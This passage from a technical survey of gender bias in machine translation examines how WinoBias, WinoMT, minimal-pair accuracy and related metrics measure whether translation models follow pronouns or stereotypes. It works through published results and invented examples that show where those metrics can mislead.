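| Neural network | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |
| Neural network, retrained to reduce bias | 63.9 | 62.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 |

Both syntax and stereotype affected the original neural network. When syntax could identify the antecedent, as in Type 2 sentences, the network's average score rose from 62.7 to 82.0, and the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 26.6 points to 13.5. The feature-based program, however, had a wider gap in Type 2 sentences, and the rule-based program scored lower on them overall.

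In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found that object pronouns such as *him* were harder to resolve for every coreference model they tested. In WinoBias, the pronoun is a subject in the Type 1 template and the object of a verb in the Type 2 template. If the 2018 neural network had the same weakness, syntax helped it more than the scores suggest.

The translation test WinoMT takes 3,160 of its 3,880 sentences from WinoBias, and half of those are Type 1. A system may handle English syntax correctly and still fail on Type 1 sentences because it lacks the world knowledge needed to resolve the pronoun. Many tests of whether a model uses "syntax" are therefore tests of coreference, for which syntax is only part of the evidence.

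### Sentences with a disputed antecedent

In some test sentences, the pronoun's antecedent is unclear even to people. In the sentence about the chief who tipped the housekeeper "because he was helpful", most readers will probably take *he* to be the housekeeper, whose help earned the tip. But if *he* is the chief, the sentence does not specify the housekeeper's gender, and translating the housekeeper as female is not an error.

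*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) quotes another WinoBias example, "The farmer knows the editor because she likes the book". The farmer may have liked a book and met its editor, or the editor may have liked a book that the farmer wrote.

Both test sets imitate an older one, the Winograd schemas, in which changing a single word changes a pronoun's antecedent. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," *they* refers to the councilmen, but changing *feared* to *advocated* makes *they* refer to the demonstrators. Comparing the two versions helps to show what each sentence means. Swapping *he* for *she* doesn't help in this way, because the rest of the sentence stays the same and any ambiguity remains.

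Gautam and colleagues found other faults in the Winogender sentences, the smaller part of WinoMT. Some broke the rules of their templates, others contained typographical errors, and the set treated different forms of a pronoun as equivalent. A few bad sentences matter little when a model scores 50%, but they limit how much we can conclude from the few errors of a very accurate model.

### A counterfactual criterion

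Corbett's method of changing one word and watching another also works for models. Suppose a sentence mentions a person with profession *j*, whose gender *a* is clear from a cue, and an unrelated person of gender *u*. Let T(a, u, j) be the gender that the translation gives to the person with the profession, with *m* for masculine and *f* for feminine. A model follows the dependency if it meets these conditions:

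- **Antecedent:** T(m, u, j) = m and T(f, u, j) = f. The output changes with the antecedent's gender, and in the right direction.
- **Unrelated noun:** T(a, m, j) = T(a, f, j). The gender of the unrelated person makes no difference.
- **Profession:** T(a, u, j) = T(a, u, k) for any two professions *j* and *k*. The stereotype makes no difference.

In a French sentence from Wisniewski and colleagues, *Le surveillant que cette femme critiquait a terminé son travail* ("The supervisor whom this woman criticized has finished his work"), the unrelated noun is *femme*. If *cet homme* ("this man") replaces *cette femme*, the translation should still contain *his*.

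If the antecedent condition held for every unrelated noun and every profession, the other two would follow from it. Researchers can test only some combinations, so it is useful to state the three conditions separately. The conditions also distinguish between the simple habits a model might have instead of grammar.

| What the model does | Antecedent | Unrelated noun | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
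| Always writes the masculine | fails | meets | meets |
| Gives each profession its usual gender | fails | meets | fails |
| Copies the gender of any gendered word it finds | meets, if there is only one | fails | meets |
| Follows the dependency | meets | meets | meets |

In the profession condition, swapping the professions in a Type 1 sentence can change the likely antecedent. If we swap them in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the likely antecedent changes because a secretary is less likely to have clients. A model that takes professions into account there is using relevant evidence. We can isolate the influence of the stereotype only if the antecedent stays the same, as it does in Type 2 sentences.

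The criterion treats the output as one gender or the other, but a model produces probabilities. We can compare them using log₂ [p(her) / p(his)], which is 0 when the two words are equally likely. The twelvefold shift that the small French–English system showed in forced decoding is a rise of 3.6 points on this scale, from −4.0 for masculine subjects to −0.4 for feminine ones. The system was sensitive to the dependency but did not reliably follow it, since "his" was still slightly more likely than "her" with feminine subjects.

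### Do the two explanations exclude each other?

It is tempting to treat evidence for association as evidence against grammar, and the reverse. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A model's choice of gender comes either from an association or from a grammatical dependency.
2. A choice that comes from an association stays the same when the antecedent's gender changes, because an association pairs a word with a gender whatever the sentence says.
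3. A choice that comes from a dependency changes when the antecedent's gender changes.
4. No choice can both change and stay the same under the same swap.

Each choice therefore has exactly one of the two explanations. The second and third premises are close to definitions and the fourth is a matter of logic, so the argument depends on the first.

One objection to separating statistical association from grammatical dependency is that a neural model learns everything from statistics, including any grammar it has. Nobody gave the French–English system a rule for possessives, so if it writes *her* after *la rédactrice*, it does so because feminine subjects and *her* occurred together in its training text. Wisniewski and colleagues interpret one of their experiments as showing that the later layers of the encoder filter out accidental co-occurrences and keep more structural information. If so,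 a network can learn something like structure from co-occurrence, and its choice of gender can be both statistical and grammatical.

The best reply distinguishes where a tendency comes from and how it works. Here, a tendency counts as an association if it ignores what the sentence says about the person. Suppose a model has learned from word counts to write *her* when *la* goes with the noun for the owner of the work, but not when it goes with another noun. That model meets the criterion above, and learning from word counts doesn't make it less sensitive to structure.

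Despite the reply, the first premise still fails, because a model can weigh both kinds of evidence. In the invented collection of 1,000 sentences from the discussion of pointwise mutual information, *she* is three times as frequent as *he* with nurses and a seventh as frequent with mechanics. A model could start from these ratios and then quadruple the odds of the gender that matches the pronoun in the sentence. On the scale log₂ (feminine / masculine), a feminine pronoun would add 2 and a masculine pronoun would subtract 2.

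| Profession | Habit alone | With *he* | With *she* | Right for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1.58 | −0.42 | 3.58 | yes |
| librarian | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | yes |
| analyst | −1.58 | −3.58 | 0.42 | yes |
| mechanic | −2.81 | −4.81 | −0.81 | no |

The model uses the pronoun equally for all four professions, but a test that recorded only the final gender would suggest that the model followed the grammar for nurses, librarians and analysts but not for mechanics.

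The argument still supports a claim about differences between translations. As with the librarian, a model's habit of giving a profession one gender cannot explain why the translation changes when only the pronoun does, but it can explain why the same swap does not change the translation's gender for mechanics.

The WinoBias experiments provide some evidence that a neural network can lose most of its reliance on stereotypes and keep its ability to use syntax, even though it learned both from text. Zhao and colleagues retrained a network after adding gender-swapped copies of the training text, replacing names with neutral labels and using word representations with less gender bias. On Type 2 sentences, the gap between its stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores fell from 13.5 points to 2.1, while the average stayed at about 82.

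Adding the two influences together, as in the table, assumes that the pronoun has the same effect for every profession. A model might instead use the pronoun only when it associates the profession weakly with a gender, and then no single number would describe the pronoun's effect. To test this, researchers have to measure the effect of the swap separately for each profession.

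## Swapping he and she: tests on stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences

If a translation model follows the pronoun in an English sentence, replacing *he* with *she* should change the gender of the person it refers to in the translation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that researchers can use to test translation systems for this.

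### How WinoMT scores a translation

Take the sentence in which the analyst consults the librarian "because she knows a lot about books". The scoring has four steps:

1. The system translates the sentence into Italian.
2. A program called fast_align, which matches the words of a text with the words of its translation, finds the Italian for "the librarian".
3. A second program reads the gender of those Italian words from their form. *La bibliotecaria* is feminine.
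4. A script compares that gender with the English pronoun. The pronoun is *she*, so the translation counts as correct.

Nobody has to write a model translation for comparison, so the same sentences work for any language whose word forms the software can analyse.

Stanovsky and colleagues computed three scores. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translation gives the profession the right gender. ΔG is the F1 score on masculine sentences minus the F1 score on feminine ones, so a positive value means the system does better on the masculine ones. ΔS is the score on stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones.

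Accuracy is slightly hard to interpret because 240 of the sentences have a neutral pronoun, and most of the target languages have no neutral form for a person. In the Italian results of Manna and colleagues, the language model Llama2 was right for 80.8% of masculine sentences and 23.3% of feminine ones. These average 52%, but its overall accuracy was 48.9%, which is the figure we get if all 240 neutral sentences count as errors. The same calculation reproduces the scores of the other models in that comparison. A perfect Italian translator would therefore score about 94%, and one that always used the masculine would score about 47%.

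### Results from 2019 and 2020

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Systran) in up to eight languages each, and two academic systems in one language each. The table gives the results for two of the commercial systems.

| Target language | Google accuracy | Google ΔG | Google ΔS | Microsoft accuracy | Microsoft ΔG | Microsoft ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
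| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 44.7 | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

ΔS was positive for every system in every language, from 5.3 for Systran's Arabic to 47.3 for Amazon's Hebrew. Stanovsky and colleagues concluded that the systems tended to rely on gender stereotypes instead of more meaningful context.

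They also tried to correct one association with another by putting "pretty" before every woman's profession and "handsome" before every man's, as in "The pretty doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. Before the change, Google translated a sentence about a baker who "always messes up the kitchen" with *el panadero*, a male baker, but correctly used *ella*, "she", for the pronoun. With "pretty" added, it used the feminine *la panadera bonita*. English grammar allows "pretty" with a man, so the improvement comes from an association between the adjective and women.

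A year later, Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020) ran the test on systems entered in an annual translation competition, translating into Czech, German, Polish and Russian (*Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*). ΔS was again always positive, ranging from 4.3 to 35.1. They concluded that all the systems consistently used spurious correlations (patterns in the training text that are irrelevant to the sentence being translated) rather than meaningful context.

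The best Czech system was right 83.6% of the time on balanced sentences, so it must have used the pronoun in many of them. A system that ignored the pronoun would give a profession the same gender with *he* as with *she*, and could be right at most half of the time. The Czech system's ΔS of 22.7 shows that stereotypes also affected its choices.

### Imaginary translators

We can see what each score measures by applying it to translators whose habits we know. Suppose the test has equal numbers of male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions, and each sentence appears once with *he* and once with *she*. The last column shows Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA), which Manna and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is the share of pairs in which both translations have the right gender.

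| Translator | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 | 0% |
| Always writes the stereotypical gender | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each sentence | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Writes the feminine only if pronoun and stereotype are both feminine | 75% | 13 | 50 | 50% |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two translators do not use the pronoun, and each gets half of the sentences right. ΔG detects only the masculine default, and ΔS detects only the stereotypes. MPA is zero for both because neither translator ever changes the gender when the pronoun changes.

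The fourth translator helps explain why Kocmi and colleagues found in 2020 that more accurate systems tended to have a larger ΔS. They concluded that better systems rely more on stereotypes. But a system that always uses the masculine has a ΔS of zero. If it learns to translate *she* as feminine for nurses before it does the same for mechanics, its accuracy and ΔS rise together, and ΔS falls again only when it learns to do so for mechanics. One of the weakest Polish systems fits the start of this path, with an accuracy of 46.1%, a ΔG of 50.3 and a ΔS of only 4.3.

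### Minimal pairs

Manna and colleagues paired the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of the same WinoMT sentence, which differ only in the pronoun. In 2025 they used 1,582 pairs to test English-to-Italian translation by the encoder-decoder systems OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART. In March 2026 they added three decoder-only models of the same size. Llama2 is a general-purpose language model, and TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on text that includes translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses, in this case for translation tasks.

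The next table adds two columns of values calculated, to within rounding, from the accuracies that Manna and colleagues published for the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Model | Both right (MPA) | Exactly one right | Neither right | Share of successful pairs with a female-stereotyped profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 6.1% | 77.7% | 16.2% | 82.3% |
| NLLB-200 | 30.2% | 61.8% | 8.0% | 69.1% |
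| mBART | 38.5% | 53.6% | 7.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama2 | 13.1% | 78.7% | 8.2% | 73.4% |
| TowerBase | 12.3% | 77.2% | 10.5% | 77.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 36.7% | 52.2% | 11.1% | 50.4% |

Every model got exactly one sentence right in more than half of the pairs, usually because it kept the same gender in both translations. OPUS-MT, Llama2 and TowerBase have a lower MPA than random guessing would give, because they rarely change the gender between the two translations.

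Instruction tuning made a large difference, but further training on text made none. TowerInstruct was right for 52.0% of feminine sentences in the full test set, compared with 22.6% for TowerBase, but accuracy on masculine sentences fell from 78.4% to 72.9%. Some of the gain in MPA therefore came from writing feminine forms more often, and MPA alone can't separate this from better use of the pronoun. Size alone didn't help either, as TowerInstruct has more than ten times as many parameters as mBART but a slightly lower MPA.

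The last column of the table gives a share of the successful pairs, not a success rate. If each kind of profession supplies half of the pairs, OPUS-MT succeeded with about 10% of the pairs about female-stereotyped professions and 2% of those about male-stereotyped ones, while TowerInstruct succeeded with about 37% and 36%. Most of the models were better at using the masculine form for a stereotypically female profession than the feminine form for a stereotypically male one. For example, none of the three encoder-decoder systems wrote *la meccanica* for a mechanic referred to as *she*.

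### What models choose when English leaves the gender open

To measure which gender a model chooses when the sentence doesn't indicate one, Manna and colleagues replaced the gendered pronouns in WinoMT with *they* and *them* and adjusted the verbs. One sentence became "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Prior Bias is the share of masculine and feminine forms the model then chooses for the profession, excluding translations in which the software finds no gender. These sentences have no correct gender, so the score measures a preference, not an error rate.

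Llama2 chose the masculine in 85.3% of cases, TowerBase in 85.6% and TowerInstruct in 75.2%. Instruction tuning seemed both to improve the use of the pronoun and to weaken the masculine default. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues extended the comparison to four target languages and to two more models tuned for translation, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, which both started from the general-purpose model Gemma2. Each cell below gives MPA, then the masculine share of Prior Bias, both in percent.

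| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 12.9 / 85.8 | 16.4 / 85.6 | 15.5 / 81.4 | 20.4 / 87.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3 / 76.3 | 43.6 / 77.7 | 37.9 / 73.3 | 46.5 / 77.2 |
| Gemma2 | 10.2 / 85.7 | 20.4 / 87.4 | 10.4 / 83.7 | 23.9 / 86.1 |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2 / 78.1 | 72.2 / 73.4 | 55.8 / 73.0 | 68.1 / 69.1 |
| TowerPlus | 64.3 / 89.1 | 87.0 / 92.8 | 70.5 / 90.6 | 79.9 / 89.4 |

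Tuning raised MPA for all three tuned models in all four languages. It weakened the masculine default in TowerInstruct and GemmaX2, as expected from the March results, but strengthened it in TowerPlus, which had the highest MPA in every language. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus started from the same model, so the difference between them must come from their tuning.

TowerPlus also reversed the usual pattern among professions. In Italian, 56% of its successful pairs involved male-stereotyped professions, although the masculine default should make these the hardest to translate as feminine.

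Prior Bias depends on *they* being a neutral replacement, which is doubtful. *They* can be plural, so in the example it could refer to the developer and the hairdresser together, or to people outside the sentence. It can also signal that the person's gender is unknown, and Italian and French writers have traditionally used the masculine in that case. A model that has learned this convention will write *il* after *they* without treating the person as a man. Rescigno and colleagues take the opposite view in their annotation guidelines, which count a masculine form as masculine even if the writer meant it generically. Whether the result counts as a bias depends on which view we take.

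### Why a failed pair doesn't prove that the model ignored the pronoun

MPA depends only on the word the model chooses, and the pronoun can have a large effect on the probabilities without changing that word. In the invented example below, a model chooses between *il* and *la* for two professions and always writes the more probable article. The rest of the probability goes to other words.

| Profession and pronoun | p(*il*) | p(*la*) | log₂ [p(*la*) / p(*il*)] | Article written |
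|---|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic, *he* | 0.98 | 0.01 | −6.61 | *il* |
| mechanic, *she* | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.00 | *il* |
| librarian, *he* | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.38 | *il* |
| librarian, *she* | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 | *la* |

For the mechanic, changing *he* to *she* raises the log-odds of *la* by 5.61 points, making the odds 49 times as high. The model still writes *il*, so the pair fails. For the librarian, the same change raises the log-odds by only 0.76 points, making the odds 1.7 times as high, and the pair succeeds. Going by MPA, we would think the model used the pronoun for the librarian and ignored it for the mechanic, although the pronoun had a far greater effect for the mechanic.

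A pair succeeds only if the log-odds are negative with *he* and positive with *she*. If a model generally defaults to the masculine, its log-odds for female-stereotyped professions start closest to zero, so a modest effect of the pronoun is enough to change the gender it chooses for them. That alone could produce the pattern found in most of the models above. An effect can also be large without changing the preferred word, as in the French–English system's choice between *his* and *her* after a feminine subject, described earlier.

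Manna and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the models ignore the available cues in most cases. The low MPA scores show that the cues usually did not change the output, which is what matters to a user, but the pronoun may still have affected the model internally.

The example also shows how TowerPlus can combine a strong default with a high MPA. If *she* raises the log-odds by six points, the model can start at −4 and still write the feminine. Prior Bias measures only which side of zero a model starts on. A model that gave *il* a probability of 0.51 and *la* 0.49 after every *they* would have a masculine Prior Bias of 100%, and so would a model that gave *il* 0.99. So TowerPlus prefers the masculine in more sentences than the other models do, but its preference in each sentence may be weaker than theirs.

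Measuring the probabilities for failed pairs would settle the matter. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues measured the probabilities of masculine and feminine articles while switching off attention heads, but only for pairs that the model had already translated correctly.

Translating both sentences of a pair correctly is better evidence, but a system can still do so by using a shortcut. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) point out in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* that a system can score highly on WinoMT by giving both people in the sentence the pronoun's gender.

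### Errors in the scoring

The scoring software also makes mistakes. In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues asked native speakers to mark the gender of the profession in 100 translations for each system and language. The software agreed with them in 87% of cases on average, while the speakers agreed with one another in 90%.

When the software finds no gender, WinoMT counts the translation as an error. In the March 2026 experiments, this happened to 9.4% of Llama2's translations, 10.3% of TowerBase's and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. Some of these translations were incoherent or left the person out, but in others the alignment or the gender analysis failed. Manna and colleagues checked that their general conclusions would hold even if all of these translations had been correct.

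The effect on MPA can be larger, since one unreadable translation is enough to fail a pair. TowerInstruct's unreadable translations would cause about 13% of pairs to fail if they always occurred two to a pair, and about 26% if they never did. Its true MPA may be considerably higher than 36.7%.

Kocmi and colleagues found that the software could not identify the gender in about 13% of Russian translations, compared with less than 2% in Czech, German and Polish. They had made lists of the masculine and feminine forms of each profession for Czech and Polish, because the software failed on 10% to 15% of the sentences without them. The systems translating into Russian all scored below 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) describes another problem in Russian, where the software labels masculine forms as neutral because writers often use them for both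 genders, so a correct translation of *he* can count as wrong.

Epicene nouns, which have one form for men and women, cause opposite scoring errors in different languages. Kocmi and colleagues counted the Czech *vedoucí* ("supervisor") as correct whatever the pronoun was. In Italian and French, the article *l'* hides the gender of the noun, so a correct *l'analista* can count as an error. This may be one reason why MPA varies between languages. All five models in the November 2026 comparison scored lower in Italian and French than in Spanish and German, which don't have *l'*. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is a reason not to conclude that the models understand English pronouns better when they translate into Spanish.

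Some professions also lack a common feminine form. Kocmi and colleagues listed 16 in Polish, including the words for mechanic, surgeon and engineer, and the systems gave women in such professions the right gender in only 1.5% of translations. A Polish translator can mark the gender by adding *pani* ("Mrs") before the masculine noun, as some systems did. In Italian, *la meccanica* usually means the science of mechanics. When a model writes *il meccanico* for a woman, the cause may be the rarity of the feminine word as well as a learned association between the job and men.

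### Natural sentences

All the tests described so far use sentences that researchers wrote to a pattern. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, suggest that such unusual sentences may themselves cause models to fall back on what they learned in training. They therefore collected BUG, a set of 108,419 sentences from Wikipedia, medical abstracts and research papers on Covid-19. They searched for 14 grammatical patterns in which a pronoun normally refers to a profession, as in "the officer who distinguished herself". The sentences average 30.6 words, about twice the average in WinoMT.

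People who checked 1,700 of the sentences in BUG, which come from natural text, found that the person's gender was labelled correctly in 85% of them. One error was "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship", where *her* may refer to the ship. BUG also has about three times as many masculine pronouns as feminine ones, and about twice as many stereotypical sentences as anti-stereotypical ones.

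Levy and colleagues tested OPUS-MT, M2M-100 and a version of mBART in eight languages. Average accuracy was 69.9%, far above the 47.6% they quote from earlier work. They attribute the difference to the many masculine and stereotypical sentences in BUG. A translator that always used the masculine would score 76% on BUG, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models use pronouns better.

ΔG and ΔS are less sensitive to this imbalance, and both were positive for every model and language. ΔS ranged from 12.4 to 24.3, similar to the results on WinoMT. The stereotype effect therefore also occurs in ordinary prose. It was larger in sentences with more pronouns, and Levy and colleagues think this may be because such sentences are more complex.

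BUG provides weaker evidence than minimal pairs about whether a model uses the pronoun, because each sentence appears with only one gender. Sentences about female engineers may differ from those about male engineers in length, subject or difficulty, and any of these differences could affect the score. Researchers could swap the pronouns in BUG and calculate MPA, but they would also have to change names and other clues to gender.

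People can also score translations by hand instead of using software. Rescigno and colleagues had annotators mark gender in natural English sentences and in their Italian translations by mBART and TowerInstruct. They found too many masculine forms and inconsistent use of feminine ones. One translation addressed the same "you" with a feminine adjective, *asciutta* ("dry"), and then with a masculine one, *bravo* ("good"). WinoMT would miss this inconsistency because it checks only the profession.

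### Larger models

Manna and colleagues used versions of their models with 7 or 9 billion parameters because of limited computing power. Tests of larger models have mostly used the older WinoMT scores. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combines WinoMT results into a fairness score from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Model | Translation fairness score |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.81 |
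| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.16 |

The large commercial models did better than the small Llama models, but the largest of the three Llama models did worst. The best model was o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier. The combined score can't show whether a model fails because of a masculine default or because of stereotypes, and it doesn't measure how often a model gets both halves of a pair right.

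Speech translation shows a similar mixture. Using a spoken version of WinoMT, *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that the performance gap between genders has a correlation of 0.54 with the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In the 2020 competition, by contrast, the systems that did worst with women tended to have small stereotype gaps. The difference would make sense if the older systems were still moving away from using masculine forms almost everywhere, while the newer ones already used many feminine forms and differed mainly in how well they handled unexpected ones.

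*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* tests some larger models on a Basque version of WinoMT, using sentences that don't specify a gender. The correlation between the models' choices of gender and Basque labour statistics was 0.487 in Spanish and 0.424 in French for GPT-5, but only 0.191 and 0.166 for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5's choices therefore match the real workforce more closely, which makes its translations more representative when the gender is unknown. But when a model strongly links professions with genders, the pronoun must also have a stronger effect for the model to correctly translate a sentence about a male housekeeper.

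## Surface rules that can pass for grammar

A translation model can get both sentences of a minimal pair right without identifying whom the pronoun refers to. It may be following a surface rule, a shortcut based on word order or the presence of a word. One such rule is to give everyone in the sentence the pronoun's gender.

### Four translators

In the first sentence of WinoMT, a developer argued with a designer "because she did not like the design". WinoMT labels *she* as the developer. The sentence does not specify the designer's gender. The table gives the choices of four imaginary translators for this sentence and for the same sentence with *he*.

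| Translator | Developer, designer with *she* | Developer, designer with *he* | MPA | Does the designer's gender change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | masculine, masculine | masculine, masculine | 0% | no |
| Always writes the stereotypical gender | masculine, feminine | masculine, feminine | 0% | no |
| Gives every profession the pronoun's gender | feminine, feminine | masculine, masculine | 100% | yes |
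| Works out whom the pronoun refers to | feminine, masculine | masculine, masculine | 100% | no |

MPA cannot distinguish the copying translator from the one that resolves the pronoun, because it scores only the developer. The two translate "designer" differently, but only in the sentence with *she*. With *he*, both write two masculine nouns. Real models behave similarly. Rescigno and colleagues found that mBART and TowerInstruct mostly chose the masculine when the English left a person's gender open.

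A feminine designer in the *she* sentence does not prove copying either, because WinoBias lists designer as a female-stereotyped profession and association alone could produce the feminine. It is more useful to check whether the designer's gender changes when the pronoun does. OPUS-MT passed this check in the librarian example at the start. It changed the librarian's gender with the pronoun but made the analyst a man both times.

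WinoMT sentences have no unrelated gendered word like *femme* in the French sentence about the supervisor, so researchers who use them have to look at the other person in the sentence.

### What happens to the other person

Saunders, Sallis and Byrne extended WinoMT in 2020 to score the translation of the person the pronoun does not refer to. Their measure, L2, is the share of sentences in which that person's translation has the pronoun's gender. A model that always used the masculine would have an L2 of 47%, because 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences are labelled masculine. A middling L2 is therefore not evidence that a model copies the pronoun's gender onto that person, so the researchers measured how much L2 changed after further training (ΔL2).

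They further trained existing English–German and English–Spanish systems on a few hundred short sentences such as "the trainer finished his work", with equal numbers of men and women. In some versions they added a tag after the profession to mark its gender, and put the same tag on the right person in the WinoMT sentences. They also restricted the new translations to gender variants of the old ones, so that little else could change.

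| Extra training sentences | German accuracy | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | | 49.6 | |
| One person, *his* or *her*, no tag | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| One person, *his* or *her*, tag | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| One person, tag only ("finished the work") | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
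| Lists of two tagged people, without a verb | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

Training on the one-person sentences with *his* and *her* greatly improved accuracy in German, to 82.3%. But the share of sentences in which the other person received the pronoun's gender rose even more. The systems now gave the pronoun's gender to the wrong person more often than to the right one, so both people must have received it in almost two thirds of the sentences.

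Saunders and colleagues suggest that the systems had learned to apply the gender to the first profession in the sentence. The other person comes first in about two thirds of WinoMT sentences, which would explain why that person matched the pronoun so often.

Interpreting the pronoun was only part of the problem. In the tag-only version, the tag stood directly after the right profession, yet L2 still rose by 24.2 points in German and 13.2 in Spanish. The systems had not learned that a gender signal can apply to one noun and not to its neighbor. The spillover almost disappeared after they were trained on sentences with two people of different genders.

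That training did not teach the systems to resolve pronouns, however. When Saunders and colleagues left the tags out of the test sentences, the system trained on two-person sentences scored 57.5% in German and 47.9% in Spanish, slightly worse than before training. The researchers then used a separate language model, RoBERTa, to decide whom the pronoun referred to and place the tag. RoBERTa agreed with the human labels in 84% of sentences, and translation accuracy rose to 79.9% in German and 77.7% in Spanish. So the translation systems could mark gender on the right noun if another program had already identified it.

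Microsoft researchers saw similar spillover after a different kind of training. Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, took sentences from their systems' training text, made copies with the genders swapped, and trained the systems further on both versions. Further training that also included handcrafted sentences and a random sample of the original training text raised WinoMT accuracy from 55.8% to 78.8% in Spanish, from 53.5% to 75.1% in French and from 41.2% to 60.2% in Italian.

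Naik and colleagues tested the sentence "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car." The original French system made both people men (*le coiffeur*, *au conducteur*). After extra training, it made both women (*la coiffeuse*, *à la conductrice*). WinoMT counts the second translation as correct because it checks only the driver. Naik and colleagues saw this pattern frequently in all three languages and suspected that the systems were using the gender of any pronoun in the sentence.

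The same French system also translated *she* as *il* ("he"), so its sentence mentions two women but uses a male pronoun for the person who crashed the car. Naik and colleagues traced this error to faulty swaps that left *she* paired with *il* in the training sentences. In "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling", for example, their program changed *He* to *She* in English and made the reporter a woman in French, but left the French *il* unchanged. WinoMT misses this error because it doesn't check the translated pronoun.

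The training sentences are a likely cause of the copying in both experiments. Saunders and colleagues used sentences about one person, and Naik and colleagues selected sentences with exactly one gendered pronoun and one listed profession. In such sentences, copying the pronoun's gender onto the profession is almost always right, so a system can do well in training without learning a more precise rule. Higher accuracy after such training is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned to resolve pronouns. The same doubt applies to the gains that Manna and colleagues found after instruction tuning, since copying would also raise MPA.

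### Sentences with only one possible gender

Copying can explain a correct translation, but not an error in a sentence where copying would have given the right answer. Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, built a large test out of such sentences. Each has one profession and a word, which they called the trigger, that shows the person's gender, as in "My nurse is a good father" and "That engineer is my sister." They used pronouns and family terms as triggers, and relied on binding theory to ensure each pronoun could refer only to the person with the profession.

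They wrote a grammar of 82 rules that generates up to 1,800,006 English sentences, then translated the sentences into 20 languages with OPUS-MT, mBART-50 and two sizes of M2M-100. As in WinoMT, software found the translated profession and identified its gender. It labelled a translation inconclusive if it could not determine the gender, usually because the translation was faulty. For instance, one system translated *engineer* into Spanish as *ingeniería* ("engineering").

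The next table gives results in percent for the larger M2M-100 model, which has 1.2 billion parameters. The fourth column leaves out inconclusive translations. The last two columns give how many points the model lost when the profession's stereotype conflicted with the trigger.

| Target language | Right | Wrong | Right, of the conclusive ones | Loss for women in male-stereotyped jobs | Loss for men in female-stereotyped jobs |
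|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74 | 24 | 76 | 21 | 13 |
| German | 73 | 26 | 74 | 31 | 13 |
| Spanish | 63 | 20 | 76 | 27 | 12 |
| French | 61 | 28 | 69 | 26 | 12 |
| Italian | 53 | 25 | 68 | 23 | 12 |
| Urdu | 44 | 34 | 56 | 1 | −2 |

Over all 20 languages, the model was right in about 60% of sentences, and its error rate ranged from 20% in Spanish to 43% in Serbian. A translator that copied the gender of any gendered word would have been right nearly every time, so the model did not follow even this crude rule consistently. Renduchintala and Williams had ruled out the usual explanation for such errors, that the pronoun might refer to someone else.

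Both the stereotype and a masculine default contributed to the errors. Accuracy on sentences about women was around 40% in most languages and exceeded 50% only in Serbian. When the researchers replaced professions with made-up words such as *plumbervist* and *farper*, the model still did better with masculine triggers, even though it could not have learned a gender for the invented words.

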